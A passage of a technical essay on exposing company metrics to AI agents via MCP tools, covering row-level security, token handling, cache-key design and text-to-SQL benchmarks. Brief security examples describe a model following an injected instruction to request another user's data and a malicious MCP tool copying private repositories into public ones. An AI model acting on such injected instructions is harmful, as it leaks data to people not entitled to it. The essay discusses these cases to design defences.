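REGAL's access rule allows or denies access to each metric. Many companies also need row-level security, which limits the data used to compute the metric. Suppose a regional manager at the invented company may see only data from the West. On 4 December, the West had 15,000 of the 60,000 iOS sessions and 90 of the 240 crashes. The manager should get a crash rate of 90 / 15,000 = 0.6%, while a national director should get 240 / 60,000 = 0.4%.

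A filter cannot extract the West's rate from a stored 0.4%, so the Gold store has to keep session and crash counts for each region. The handler then has to add up the counts for the regions that the caller may see.

### One request, from login to log

The regional manager asks for the iOS crash rate on 4 December:

1. The manager logs in, and the company's authorization server gives the client an access token. This is a short-lived credential that identifies the manager and works only at this tool server.
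2. The model requests `get_crash_rate` with "ios" and "2026-12-04". The client attaches the token, which the model never sees.
3. The server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and was meant for this server.
4. The server reads the metric's access category, `app_quality`, and checks that the manager has it.
5. The server looks up the manager's row rule, which is the West only.
6. The handler adds that rule to the query and runs it.
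7. The server logs the call, caches the result and returns 0.006.

The query in step 6 could look like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(crashed_sessions) * 1.0 / SUM(sessions)
FROM   gold_daily_crashes
WHERE  platform = 'ios' AND day = '2026-12-04'   -- from the model's call
  AND  region IN ('West')                        -- from the manager's row rule
```

The model does not control the last line. If the tool took the user's name as an argument, a model following an injected instruction could enter the director's name instead. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* similarly says that a server should store data it keeps between calls under a user ID from the verified token, not one that the client supplies.

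The tool can still offer a `region` argument so that the director can ask about one region. The handler has to use only the regions that are both requested and permitted. If the regional manager asks for the East, which they aren't permitted to see, the handler should return an error, because a result of zero would suggest that the East had no crashes that day.

MCP covers the first few of these steps. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the token with every web request and the server to answer an invalid token with error 401. If the token is valid but lacks a permission, the server should answer with error 403 and name the missing scope, a permission label such as `files:read`. The client can then ask the user to grant it. The specification leaves each server to define what its scopes mean and has no format for row rules, so the company has to build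 steps 4 to 6 itself.

Authorization is also optional in MCP. Its authorization rules apply to servers that clients reach over the web. A server running on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as a password in the computer's settings. If several people share an agent that runs this way, the server can't tell them apart.

The July revision made one of these checks easier by putting the tool's name in a header of each web request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway in front of the server can now refuse a call without reading its contents. In REGAL, the tool's name identifies the metric, so the gateway can use the header to control access to each metric. With a single `get_metric` tool, the header would be the same for crash rates and salaries, and the gateway would have to read the arguments.

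### Whose credentials reach the data

The tool server needs its own credentials to read the Gold store. The simplest arrangement is one database account that can read everything. The database then can't distinguish the regional manager from the director, so a handler that omits the region filter gives the regional manager the national figure. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The database log attributes every query to the same account, so it doesn't show which user was behind it.

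MCP forbids a tool server from forwarding the user's token to the next system. If the tool server passed a manager's token to a telemetry service that accepted it, the manager's client, or anyone who stole the token, could call the service directly and bypass the tool server's access checks, call limits and log. The service's log might also show the wrong source for each request, which would make an incident harder to investigate.

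The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject tokens issued for other services. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

Kraishan's scan of public servers also checked for both mistakes, flagging 98 servers for forwarding tokens and 127 for giving themselves overly broad authority. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates rates of 0.54% and 0.21%. The second figure is weak evidence about shared database accounts, because the database usually stores an account's permissions and the scanner read only the server's code. Leaving the server open, for instance by disabling authentication or accepting connections on every network interface, was more common, with a corrected estimate of 6.8%.

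Passing on the correct identity can still be unsafe if that identity has too many permissions. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published two months before the July revision, describes such a case. Users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one, although the user had intended neither.

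### Checks in the tool and in the database

The company could put the row rule in the handler, in the database or in both. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rule could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE gold_daily_crashes ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_regions ON gold_daily_crashes
  USING (region = ANY (string_to_array(current_setting('app.regions'), ',')));
```

Before each query, the handler sets `app.regions` to "West" for that transaction only. The database then hides rows from all other regions, even if the query has no region filter. If the handler doesn't set it, the query fails or finds no rows. PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from such rules by default, so the tool server has to use a different account.

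| Situation | Check in the tool | Row rule in the database |
|---|---|---|
| A user may see one metric but not another from the same table | Can refuse the second metric | Can't distinguish them by rows alone |
| A new handler omits the region filter | Fails | Hides the other regions |
| Someone queries the database without the tool | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| An engineer adds a Gold table and forgets its row rule | Filters the rows | Fails |
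| The answer comes from the tool server's cache | Applies, if it runs before the cache lookup | Doesn't apply |

Using both checks is safer because each catches some mistakes that the other misses, but both rely on the staff directory. If the directory wrongly lists the regional manager as a national one, the handler sends the wrong regions to the database, and both checks let the national figure through.

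### The GROUND experiment

*GROUND*, by Pillai, a data engineer at Cox Automotive, is the most detailed test of access rules for agents that query company data. It has the model write a database query, rather than generating tools for it, and a program checks the query before it runs.

GROUND puts the semantic layer and the rule for which rows the user may see in the model's prompt. The model writes a query, and the program checks its tables, joins, formula, level of aggregation, filters, access restriction and likely cost. If the program finds a fault, it sends the model a list of what to fix, up to three times. The model can also decline to write a query.

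Pillai built an artificial database of car dealers and wrote 100 questions, 82 of which called for a query. The other 18 called for a refusal or a request for clarification. The questions came from four imaginary users: a national administrator, a manager for the West, a user at one group of dealers and a user at a single dealer. Four systems answered them, all using Claude Opus 4.8:

| What the system had | Access violations | Required filters missing | Correct values | Tokens per question |
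|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database schema | 78% | 78% | 0% | 2,140 |
| Retrieved table descriptions | 53% | 53% | 0% | 1,574 |
| Metric definitions | 35% | 0% | 50% | 6,102 |
| GROUND: definitions, row rule and validation | 0% | 0% | 95.1% | 10,714 |

In one case, the manager for the West asked for last month's service revenue. Given only the schema, the model totaled revenue for the whole country and included work that the metric should leave out. GROUND's query applied every required filter and covered only the West.

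A query fails the access check if it lacks the user's restriction or doesn't exclude inactive dealers, so the 78% isn't a leak rate. With only the schema, 78 of the 82 queries ran (95.1%), and 78 questions counted as violations. With retrieved descriptions, both numbers are 53. Apparently every query from these two systems that ran failed the check, including those for the national administrator, who may see every active dealer.

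The 35% is a better measure of missing restrictions. With metric definitions, the model never left out a required filter, and those filters normally include the active-dealer filter.

#### Supplying the rule and enforcing it

Pillai concludes that metric definitions alone don't protect the data and that access needs an explicit, enforced policy. The experiment supports the first part. All four systems knew who was asking, but only GROUND knew which rows that user could see, so the other three had to guess. Their failures show that a model can't reliably follow a rule nobody has given it. They don't show what validation adds, because the experiment left out two combinations:

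| | No validation | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't have the row rule | 35% violations | Not tested |
| Model has the row rule | Not tested | 0% violations |

The number of retries gives a rough estimate of the missing result, the violation rate without validation. Only 9 of GROUND's 82 questions needed a revision for any kind of fault. Even if all nine first attempts had broken the access rule, there would have been 9 violations in 100 questions, far below 35. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from telling the model the rule, though GROUND's prompt also contained approved joins and other guidance that the third system lacked.

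Validation could still be worthwhile because even a few leaks may be unacceptable. These questions also came from ordinary users, whereas in Microsoft's mostly adversarial test, prompt instructions alone failed in about a quarter of cases.

The zero violation count is weaker evidence than it appears, because the experiment counts violations with the same access check that GROUND uses to send back failing queries. A leak that the check can't recognise would therefore count as a success. Because the check partly relies on matching patterns in the query's text, it might pass a query that restricts one part to the West and leaves another part unrestricted. Pillai acknowledges that this arrangement favours GROUND and that the checks may miss violations in adversarial queries. A row rule in the database doesn't have this weakness, since it applies however the query is written.

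#### Vehicle-safety data and other models

The second experiment has a more independent check. Pillai took 271,718 consumer complaints from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, and added invented access rules that let each carmaker's analyst see only complaints about that carmaker. Pillai also wrote the correct queries for all 40 questions by hand, whereas in the first experiment software had generated most of them from the semantic layer.

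| What the system had | Access violations | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Database schema | 33% | 65% |
| Retrieved table descriptions | 25% | 62% |
| Metric definitions | 33% | 68% |
| GROUND | 0% | 100% |

GROUND's correct values are good evidence that it restricted the data properly, because including complaints about other carmakers would usually have changed the totals. It even handled Ford, whose analyst should see complaints about both Ford and Lincoln cars. In three later runs on the same questions, it was 97.1% accurate.

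The metric definitions didn't reduce access violations here. The fall from 78% to 35% in the first experiment may therefore have come mostly from the filter for inactive dealers, rather than from a better understanding of who could see what.

Pillai then wrote 40 harder questions about the same data and tried four models. Many of the questions asked for metrics that sounded plausible but had no definition. The figures without GROUND are averages for the two systems that had no metric definitions:

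| Model | Violations without GROUND | Violations with GROUND | Correct without GROUND | Correct with GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 0% | 50% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 0% | 71% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.5% | 0% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 0% | 32% | 25% |

GROUND had no recorded access violations with any model in three runs, but it didn't make the weaker models more accurate. Llama produced a query that ran for only 63% of the questions that needed one, down from 95%. Pillai suggests the long prompt overburdened the model.

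The validator also can't enforce good judgement. In all three runs, Opus invented a formula to answer a question about year-over-year change. It should have refused, because the semantic layer had no such metric.

#### The cost, and what carries over to REGAL

GROUND used five times as many tokens per question as the system with only the schema, and took 7.8 seconds instead of 6.1. Most of the extra tokens were the semantic layer and access rule in the prompt, and retries added little. Since the semantic layer is the same for every question, Pillai expects that reusing the model's processing of it would avoid much of this overhead, but didn't test this.

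A generated tool avoids most of this overhead. The handler for `get_crash_rate` adds the region filter in code, so the model doesn't need the rule or the table structure. GROUND's evidence supports checking access outside the model, just before the data leave the database. It doesn't show that generating tools from a registry prevents drift, or that a compile step adds the right filter to every handler. Agrawal didn't measure REGAL's access control either.

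### How long to keep a result

Agents can ask for the same figure several times while working through a problem, and many users may want it on the same morning. REGAL saves repeated work by caching results for a time that depends on the metric's volatility. Agrawal doesn't publish the durations, but a company might choose these:

| Figure | When it changes | Cache duration |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate for a past day | When phones upload old sessions | 24 hours |
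| Crash rate so far today | Every few minutes | 5 minutes |
| Whether a release is live | At any moment | None |

Even a short cache duration can prevent many database queries. If agents request today's iOS crash rate 600 times in an hour, a five-minute cache reduces that to about 12 queries, but an answer can be up to five minutes older than the data in the Gold store.

Volatility accounts only for changes in the data. The correct answer also depends on who is asking and on how the company currently defines the metric, and either can change while the data stay the same.

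### What the cache key has to contain

A cache stores each result under a key and returns it when a later request produces the same key. The example handler for the registry entry built its key from the metric, its version, the platform and the date. That was enough while everyone saw the same figure, but once the handler filters by region, requests that should return different figures can share a key.

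Suppose the national director asks for the iOS crash rate at 9:00, and the server caches 0.4%. At 9:10 the regional manager makes the same request. The manager has access to app-quality metrics, so the category check passes. Both requests have the same cache key, so the server returns the national 0.4% instead of the West's 0.6%. The database's row rule can't prevent this, because the manager's request never reaches the database. If the manager had asked first, the director would have received 0.6% and might have thought the whole country had a problem.

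The second failure comes from a changed definition. Suppose the engineers leave the version out of the key and set a one-hour cache. At 10:05 they switch to the formula that ignores background crashes, and the pipeline has already recalculated the stored results:

| Time | Event | Key without version | Key with version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The director's agent asks | 0.4%, cached until 11:00 | 0.4%, cached for version 1 |
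| 10:05 | The server loads version 2 | Old result stays in use | Old result no longer matches |
| 10:20 | The agent asks again | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 11:00 | The old result expires | Next answer is 0.3% | No effect |

For 55 minutes, the tool's description covers only crashes on screen, while its answers can still include crashes in the background. This is tool drift again, even though the engineers changed the description and the formula together.

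Clearing the cache at 10:05 would nearly solve the problem, but a request that began a moment earlier could finish its calculation with the old formula and store the result just after the clearing. That result would last another hour. If the key includes the version, the server stores that late result under version 1, where no new request will find it. The version can be a hash of the registry entry, so nobody has to remember to raise a number.

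Both failures follow from the same requirement. Two requests may share a cached result only if the server would calculate the same answer for both. The answer depends on five things:

```
answer = f(metric, definition version, arguments, access rule, data)
```

The first four belong in the key. For the manager's request, it would be:

```
("crash_rate", version 2, "ios", "2026-12-04", regions: ["West"])
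```

The arguments in the cache key have to be in their final form. If the tool accepted "yesterday" as a date, a result cached at 23:50 on 5 December would be for 4 December. Twenty minutes later, "yesterday" would mean 5 December, but the key would still match. The handler should therefore convert the word to a date before it builds the key. If the company also hides certain columns from some users, the access part of the key has to include that rule.

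The cache key works better with the list of permitted regions than with the user's name. If it used names, 50 managers for the West would each trigger a separate query for the same number. A manager who moved from the West to the East would also keep getting the West's cached figures until they expired. A key based on regions changes as soon as the manager's region does, provided the server looks up the current region on each call. If the server reads the region from the access token instead, the old region remains in effect until the token expires.

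The server also has to check the access category before every cache lookup, because the key doesn't show whether the user has lost access to the metric since the last call. And it has to log answers from the cache, since the database has no record of them.

The cache key includes every part of the formula except the data. The cache duration limits how old the data can be, but a correction may need to take effect sooner, for instance after the pipeline has counted some sessions twice. The company could delete cached results in response to the same database events that trigger REGAL's alerts. The database may send an event more than once, but deleting a result twice does no harm.

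### What MCP specifies about caching

The July revision added caching rules to MCP, but they don't cover the results of `tools/call`. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) says the server must attach two hints, one for how long a response stays valid and one for who else may see it, when it describes itself, lists what it offers or returns the contents of a resource (a piece of data with its own address). The protocol gives a client no such guidance for a tool result such as a crash rate, so the server has to manage that cache itself.

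The `ttlMs` hint suggests how long the client can reuse a response, and the `cacheScope` hint specifies who may share it. A "public" response can go to any user, even if the server required a login to produce it. A "private" response may be reused only for requests with the same authorization, so a different access token needs a separate cache.

These rules matter when a company hides tools from some users. Suppose the director's tool list includes revenue metrics that the regional manager isn't allowed to see. If the server marks the list "public", a shared gateway could show it to the manager. The manager would learn the names and descriptions of the hidden tools, and could call them if hiding them was the server's only protection. The specification therefore forbids servers from relying on `cacheScope` alone and requires separate access checks.

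*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind these rules, requires `cacheScope` because no default would be safe for older servers, but a comment in its schema gives "public" as the default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python SDK marks every response as private and immediately out of date unless the developer chooses otherwise.

Caching the tool list can also cause a brief mismatch. If a client fetched the list at 10:04 with the specification's sample cache duration of five minutes, it could show the model the version 1 description until 10:09. Calls after 10:05 would return the version 2 figure, so the agent would describe 0.3% as the rate for all crashes. A change notification immediately invalidates the cached list if the client has subscribed. Without one, the mismatch can last longer than five minutes, because a client may keep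 using an old list when it can't reach the server.

A company could offer its metrics as resources instead of tools, and the caching hints would apply. But MCP's cache key for a resource consists of the request type and the resource's address, with no separate field for the version of a metric's definition. An address such as `metrics/crash_rate/ios/2026-12-04` would stay the same after the formula changed, so a client could keep using the old figure until it expired or a notification arrived. Adding a version such as `v2` to the address would fix this.

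None of these measures covers results that are already in the model's context. Suppose the director and the regional manager use the same agent in a shared chat. The director asks for the national crash rate, and the answer stays in the conversation. When the manager asks about it later, the model can repeat 0.4% without calling a tool, so the server doesn't check the manager's access. The NSA lists long-lived and overlapping contexts among the ways MCP systems can leak data. The company can avoid this by giving each user a separate conversation, or by limiting a shared one to figures that everyone in it may see.

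## Declared metrics compared with queries and code written by the model

Eventually, a manager at the invented company will ask for something the registry lacks, such as whether the app crashes more often on phones low on storage. The sessions table may well have a column for free storage, but an agent limited to declared metrics can't use it until an engineer adds an entry. An agent that uses text-to-SQL, which means writing its own queries in SQL, the language most databases use, could try immediately.

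That agent can also get the ordinary crash rate wrong. Asked for the iOS figure for 4 December, it might find a table of crash reports and join it to the sessions:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(r.report_id) * 1.0 / COUNT(*)
FROM   sessions s LEFT JOIN crash_reports r ON r.session_id = s.id
WHERE  s.platform = 'ios' AND s.day = '2026-12-04'
```

Some phones sent more than one report for the same crash, so the 240 crashed sessions have 300 reports. The join produces a row for each report, and the query returns 300 / 60,060, or 0.5%, instead of 0.4%. The query runs without an error, and 0.5% looks plausible. An engineer chose the formula for `get_crash_rate` in advance, so calling it can't introduce this mistake.

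### REGAL's case against text-to-SQL

Agrawal considered letting the agent query the Gold store directly and rejected the idea for three reasons. A generated query can be valid SQL and still join the wrong tables, apply the wrong filter or expose restricted fields. It can also scan an entire table because it lacks a filter, which makes the waiting time unpredictable. And a company that allows any query has far more to audit, so it needs a sandbox, a query checker and cost limits.

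Databases already provide some of these protections, such as read-only accounts, row-level security and time limits, which work however the model writes its query. GROUND's checker shows that a company can add others. A registry also takes work, since engineers have to maintain its entries, compile step and pipeline.

The first objection is also weaker for the Gold store than for raw tables, because the model only has to select a value that has already been calculated. It could still pick the wrong row or average two daily rates, but an agent that calls `get_crash_rate` can make similar mistakes. Much of REGAL's protection against wrong formulas therefore comes from calculating metrics in advance, whether or not the agent can write SQL.

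Agrawal acknowledges that REGAL gives up "maximal query expressiveness" for determinism and governance. There is no text-to-SQL comparison for REGAL itself, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of semantic layers.

### dbt Labs' benchmark

*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compares the two methods on 11 questions about the claims, policies and premiums of an invented insurance company. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells the semantic layer they tested. In the text-to-SQL runs, the model received the whole database schema and wrote a query. In the semantic-layer runs, it chose a metric and the categories to group it by, and dbt's software wrote the query. Each model answered each question 20 times with each method.

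dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* marks three of the questions as "too many hops", where a hop is a join from one table to the next. The insurance database spreads its data over many small tables, and these questions need a longer chain of joins than the semantic layer can express. The results below include dbt Labs' original 2023 test with GPT-4:

| Questions | SQL, GPT-4 (2023) | SQL, Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Semantic layer, GPT-4 (2023) | Semantic layer, Sonnet 4.6 | Semantic layer, GPT-5.3 Codex |
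|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 that the semantic layer can express | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| The 3 that it can't | 48.3% | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after adding three tables | Not tested | 90.0% | 84.1% | Not tested | 98.2% | 100% |

Text-to-SQL nearly doubled its accuracy between 2023 and 2026. The semantic layer's accuracy reached 100% on the eight questions it could express, but dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) reports that every model using it scored zero on the other three in both years. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote correct SQL for those three every time. On the original tables, the semantic layer's overall lead is therefore only 8.2 percentage points, slightly less than one question out of eleven.

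To remove the zeros, Ganz and Perigaud asked an LLM to make all 11 questions answerable by adding as few tables as possible. It joined some of the existing tables into three new ones, which raised text-to-SQL accuracy by 25.5 points for Sonnet and 19.6 for Codex. With the new tables in place, switching from SQL to the semantic layer added another 8.2 and 15.9 points. The new tables therefore improved accuracy more than the subsequent switch to the semantic layer. But the LLM had already seen the questions when it designed the tables, which a company can't arrange for future questions.

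Ganz and Perigaud care most about how each method fails. Text-to-SQL tends to return a plausible wrong number, while the semantic layer returns an error message. They write that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data", which is too strong because a model can request a real metric that doesn't answer the question. In a preliminary comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% on the eight questions, which is roughly what it would score if it failed one of them nearly every time. Sonnet's 98.2% in the last row means four misses in 220 runs. Ganz and Perigaud don't say how many of these misses were error messages and how many were wrong numbers.

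Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for figures that go to boards and auditors, and text-to-SQL for exploration and for questions the layer doesn't cover. Their results suggest that this combination would do well even on the original tables. An agent that used the semantic layer for eight questions and its own SQL for three would have scored (8 × 100% + 3 × 70%) / 11 = 91.8% with Sonnet, and 100% with Codex. This is a rough indication at best, because the test had only 11 questions. The test also put the full schema of about 15 tables in the prompt, which they call impractical for larger databases.

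### Definitions without restriction

dbt's semantic layer supplies definitions and also stops the model from writing SQL, so its benchmark can't show which of the two matters more. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, the models always wrote their own SQL. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another semantic-layer vendor. They asked three models 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables. Each model had one attempt with only the schema and one with the schema plus a document that explained the company's measures, conventions and ambiguous terms.

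The document was about 2,200 tokens long. The paper gives its size as 4 KB, though its 8,969 characters would take up nearly 9. One question dropped out because its reference query needed too much memory, which left 99:

| Model | Schema only | With the document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
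| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains of 17 to 23 points are much larger than the differences between models. Many came from the document's explanations of conventions that aren't visible in any schema. For example, the inventory table records each product's stock count every day. Without the document, models often added up the counts for all the days and reported about 1,000 times the real stock. They also calculated "last quarter" from today's date and found nothing, because the data ends in 2009.

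Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, which might favour the two Claude models, but it judged both conditions in the same way, so any such bias is unlikely to explain the gains. A bigger concern is that the analyst who wrote the document already knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions.

This experiment is good evidence for writing definitions down but not for restricting the agent, because the models could ignore the document. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect an enforced semantic layer to do at least as well. dbt's three zeros are a reason to doubt this, since enforcement also blocks questions that the model would have answered correctly. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also mention an internal experiment in which an agent had to find equivalent knowledge with tools. The agent did no better than a model with only the schema, but they give no details.

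Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Many of the wrong answers were to questions that asked for percentiles, correlations or rankings the document didn't define. A metric registry would also lack those calculations until someone declared them, but at least its agent would have no tool for attempting them.

### When the tables explain themselves

Some databases may not need a semantic layer. In *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?*, the database company MotherDuck reports about 95% accuracy from the schema alone on 500 questions from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. Its agents could inspect the tables and test queries before answering, and typically made six or seven tool calls per question. The databases were small, with seven tables on average and at most 13.

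The 95% depends heavily on the scoring. MotherDuck developed its rules on 151 questions and then applied them to the other 349:

| Scoring rule, each added to the ones above | Correct on the 349 questions |
|---|---|
| Same result as BIRD's reference query | 58.2% |
| Accept corrected reference answers | 58.5% |
| Ignore rounding, duplicate rows and extra columns | 65.5% |
| Accept whatever an LLM judge thinks a person would accept | 94.4% |

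Strict scoring is too harsh. MotherDuck found 49 wrong reference queries among the first 151 questions, one of which counted students when the question asked about a school's score. But the judge alone adds 29 points, often by accepting answers with missing or extra rows because the model's reading of the question was defensible.

Managers all need the same version of a company metric, even when several are defensible, as with crash rates per session and per user. A manager who receives a single number in a chat is in a poor position to check it, although MotherDuck argues that real products always have a person or an LLM checking the results.

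Models score lower on larger databases. Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, tested 28 models on 201 questions that employees of the database company ClickHouse had asked its internal agent. The company replaced its confidential data with an artificial copy of 18 tables and 865 columns, most of them customer records. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 65.7% correctly, and its whole run cost $1, compared with $52 for Claude Fable 5.1.

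Wrong plans caused 53% to 82% of the failures for every model that had a substantial number of them. Almost none of the failures were queries that wouldn't run. Fable 5.1 planned better than most, but 28% of its failures came from using the wrong data, such as the wrong column or level of aggregation. A metric declaration sets the column and level of aggregation in advance.

Brown had no verified answers, so three other models each attempted every question, and a result counted as correct if at least two of them agreed on it. Brown dropped the 39 questions where all three disagreed, which probably made the test easier. Two models can also agree on the same mistake, so the 76.6% could be too high or too low.

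Anthropic's data warehouse is an extreme case, with potentially millions of columns. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude answered at most 21% of the company's test questions correctly without written guidance about the data, and answers more than 95% correctly with it. MotherDuck found a similar but weaker pattern. Adding comments to every column changed accuracy by 0.2 points across the 349 questions, but by 8.7 points on the database with the most confusing schema. Comments slightly reduced accuracy on the database with the clearest schema.

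#### Complicated rules over simple tables

MotherDuck then tried DABStep, a set of questions about card payments with clear tables but difficult business rules. One transaction can match several fee rules, and the company has to add up all the fees. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes three attempts. Searching the rules for relevant passages gave 88% accuracy. Putting everything in the prompt and adding helpful views to the database gave 93%. Leaving the data unchanged and letting the agent look up rules in an organised set of text files gave correct answers to all 445 questions.

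The last figure doesn't predict performance on new questions. MotherDuck kept revising the text until the agent made no errors on the same 445 questions, and excluded five others whose official answers it considered wrong. It also tuned the text for one inexpensive model, Gemini 3 Flash, and warns that two departments using different models could get different answers from the same files. A compiled formula avoids that problem, because `get_crash_rate` returns 0.4% whichever model calls it.

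#### Bodo's rerun of dbt's questions

The software company Bodo offers a way around much of the modelling work. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) ran the same 11 questions 20 times each on the original tables, and all 220 answers were correct. Muller-Molina gives dbt's best result as 98.2%, but Ganz and Perigaud also reported 100% with Codex after adding tables.

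The model in Bodo's system writes PyDough, a language for describing calculations over connected collections of data. Software first examines the database and builds a map of its tables and relationships, and an inexpensive LLM adds descriptions of the columns. To find a policy's holder, the model follows a link on this map, and a compiler writes the SQL join. If the model uses a link that doesn't exist, the compiler returns an error. For each question, the system produces three candidate queries and compares their results. If the results differ, another LLM call chooses between them. A question takes about 11 model calls and costs 1.5 cents.

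The 20 runs of each question contained 11 different queries on average, but all of them produced the right result, so an agent can give consistent answers without repeating the same query. However, any developer could easily tune a system to 11 published questions, and Bodo replaced dbt's hosted system with a local database, so the conditions differed.

Software can often work out from the data how policies connect to their holders, but not whether the company wants background crashes included in its crash rate. When Anthropic had an LLM write metric definitions from raw tables and past queries, the definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities they were supposed to remove. Anthropic's agent did worse with them than with a smaller set written by people.

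### The case for general tools

Some developers object less to declared metrics than to the number of tools they create. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, recommends presenting MCP tools to the model as functions it can use in a program. The agent looks through a folder of tool files, opens only the ones it needs, and writes code that calls them. For a crash rate over the past 30 days, it might write this:

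```python
crashed = total = 0
for day in last_30_days:
    r = get_session_counts(platform="ios", date=day)
    crashed += r["crashed"]
    total   += r["total"]
print(crashed / total)
```

The model sees one number instead of 30 results. With ordinary tool calls, data can pass through the model's context twice when the model copies a result into the next call. Anthropic estimates that moving the transcript of a two-hour meeting between services this way could use an extra 50,000 tokens.

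In Anthropic's example, loading only the necessary definitions cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. The example has a very large number of tools, so an agent with 40 metrics would save much less. Deferred tool loading, which OpenAI's tool search already offers, provides part of this saving without running code.

With code execution, the model also controls the formula. `get_session_counts` could be a declared tool with a reviewed definition of a crash, but the model would still write the sum and the division. If the tool returned only daily rates, the model might simply average them. Anthropic acknowledges that running code written by a model requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't need.

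#### Vercel's data agent

Vercel, a web-hosting company, built something close to REGAL's one tool per metric and then abandoned it. Its employees asked an agent called d0 business questions in Slack. Vercel says it removed 80% of the agent's tools, stopped writing a new tool for every key performance indicator, and let the agent query its data warehouse through a read-only schema.

ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) summarises the results. The old agent had 18 specialised tools and succeeded 80% of the time. The new one succeeded every time, ran 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens. But the test had only five questions, so the improvement from 80% to 100% is one more correct answer. The improvements in speed and token use are more believable because they don't depend on a single answer.

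Vercel removed the restriction but kept its written definitions, much as Rumiantsau and Fokeev did in their experiment. The new agent explores the files of a Cube semantic layer with standard command-line programs and then writes a query. ZenML later reported that the agent has one tool for these commands and another for running SQL. Vercel says the open-source version also reads YAML files that describe each table, its fields and its joins.

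A general command line is a poor substitute for a database query, though. Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, compared the two on questions about GitHub issues and code changes:

| Agent's tools | Correct answers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Command line only | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |

An agent with both SQL and the command line also reached 100%, but used about twice as many tokens as one with SQL alone because it checked its SQL results with the command line. This fits Vercel's final design, in which the agent reads definitions with the command line and gets the numbers with SQL.

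### Designs in between

#### One tool with more arguments

A company can extend the reach of the single `get_metric` tool by letting the agent also choose how to divide the result:

```
query_metric(metric: one of 40 names,
             group_by: up to 2 of 12 declared categories,
             platform, start, end)
```

With 12 categories, such as phone model, app version and country, the agent can choose none, one or two of them in 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 ways. With 40 formulas, that makes 40 × 79 = 3,160 kinds of breakdown. If free storage is one of the categories, the manager in the opening example gets an answer without anyone adding a new metric. The server adds up sessions and crashes within each group before dividing, so the model can't average the rates incorrectly.

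Storing every breakdown in advance could take a lot of space, so the server would probably calculate some on request. The tool also can't produce a new formula, so if a manager asks for the median time between a user's first and second crash, the agent will still have nothing to call.

#### Falling back to SQL and reviewing what comes back

Anthropic requires its internal agent to try the semantic layer first and write SQL only if no metric fits. The rule is a written instruction, so the agent can break it. To discourage this, the instructions list common excuses for skipping the semantic layer, such as needing a join or an unusual date range, with a reply to each.

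Every reply ends with a note on whether the figure came from the semantic layer, a reviewed table or raw data, how recent the data is, and which team owns it. A second agent challenges each answer before the user sees it. This raised accuracy by 6% in Anthropic's tests, but used 32% more tokens and took 72% longer. Anthropic admits it has no robust way to catch a wrong answer that looks right and nobody questions.

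A company could use the fallback to decide what to declare next:

1. The agent finds no metric for crashes on phones with little storage. It writes a query and marks the answer as unreviewed.
2. The server logs the question and the query.
3. If managers keep asking, an agent drafts a registry entry from the logged query.
4. An engineer checks the formula, filters and description, then merges the entry.
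5. The compile step turns it into a tool.

This keeps Agrawal's rule that agents can't create metrics while they run, because a person approves each one. Anthropic already handles corrections in a similar way. Every few hours, an agent looks for messages in which colleagues dispute an answer, drafts a one-line fix to the written guidance, and sends it to the responsible team for review.

The engineer's review is the important step, because saved queries can't serve as a registry until someone decides which ones are right. Anthropic also gave its agent thousands of queries from old dashboards and analyses. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, even though those files contained the information needed for about 80% of the questions the agent had got wrong.

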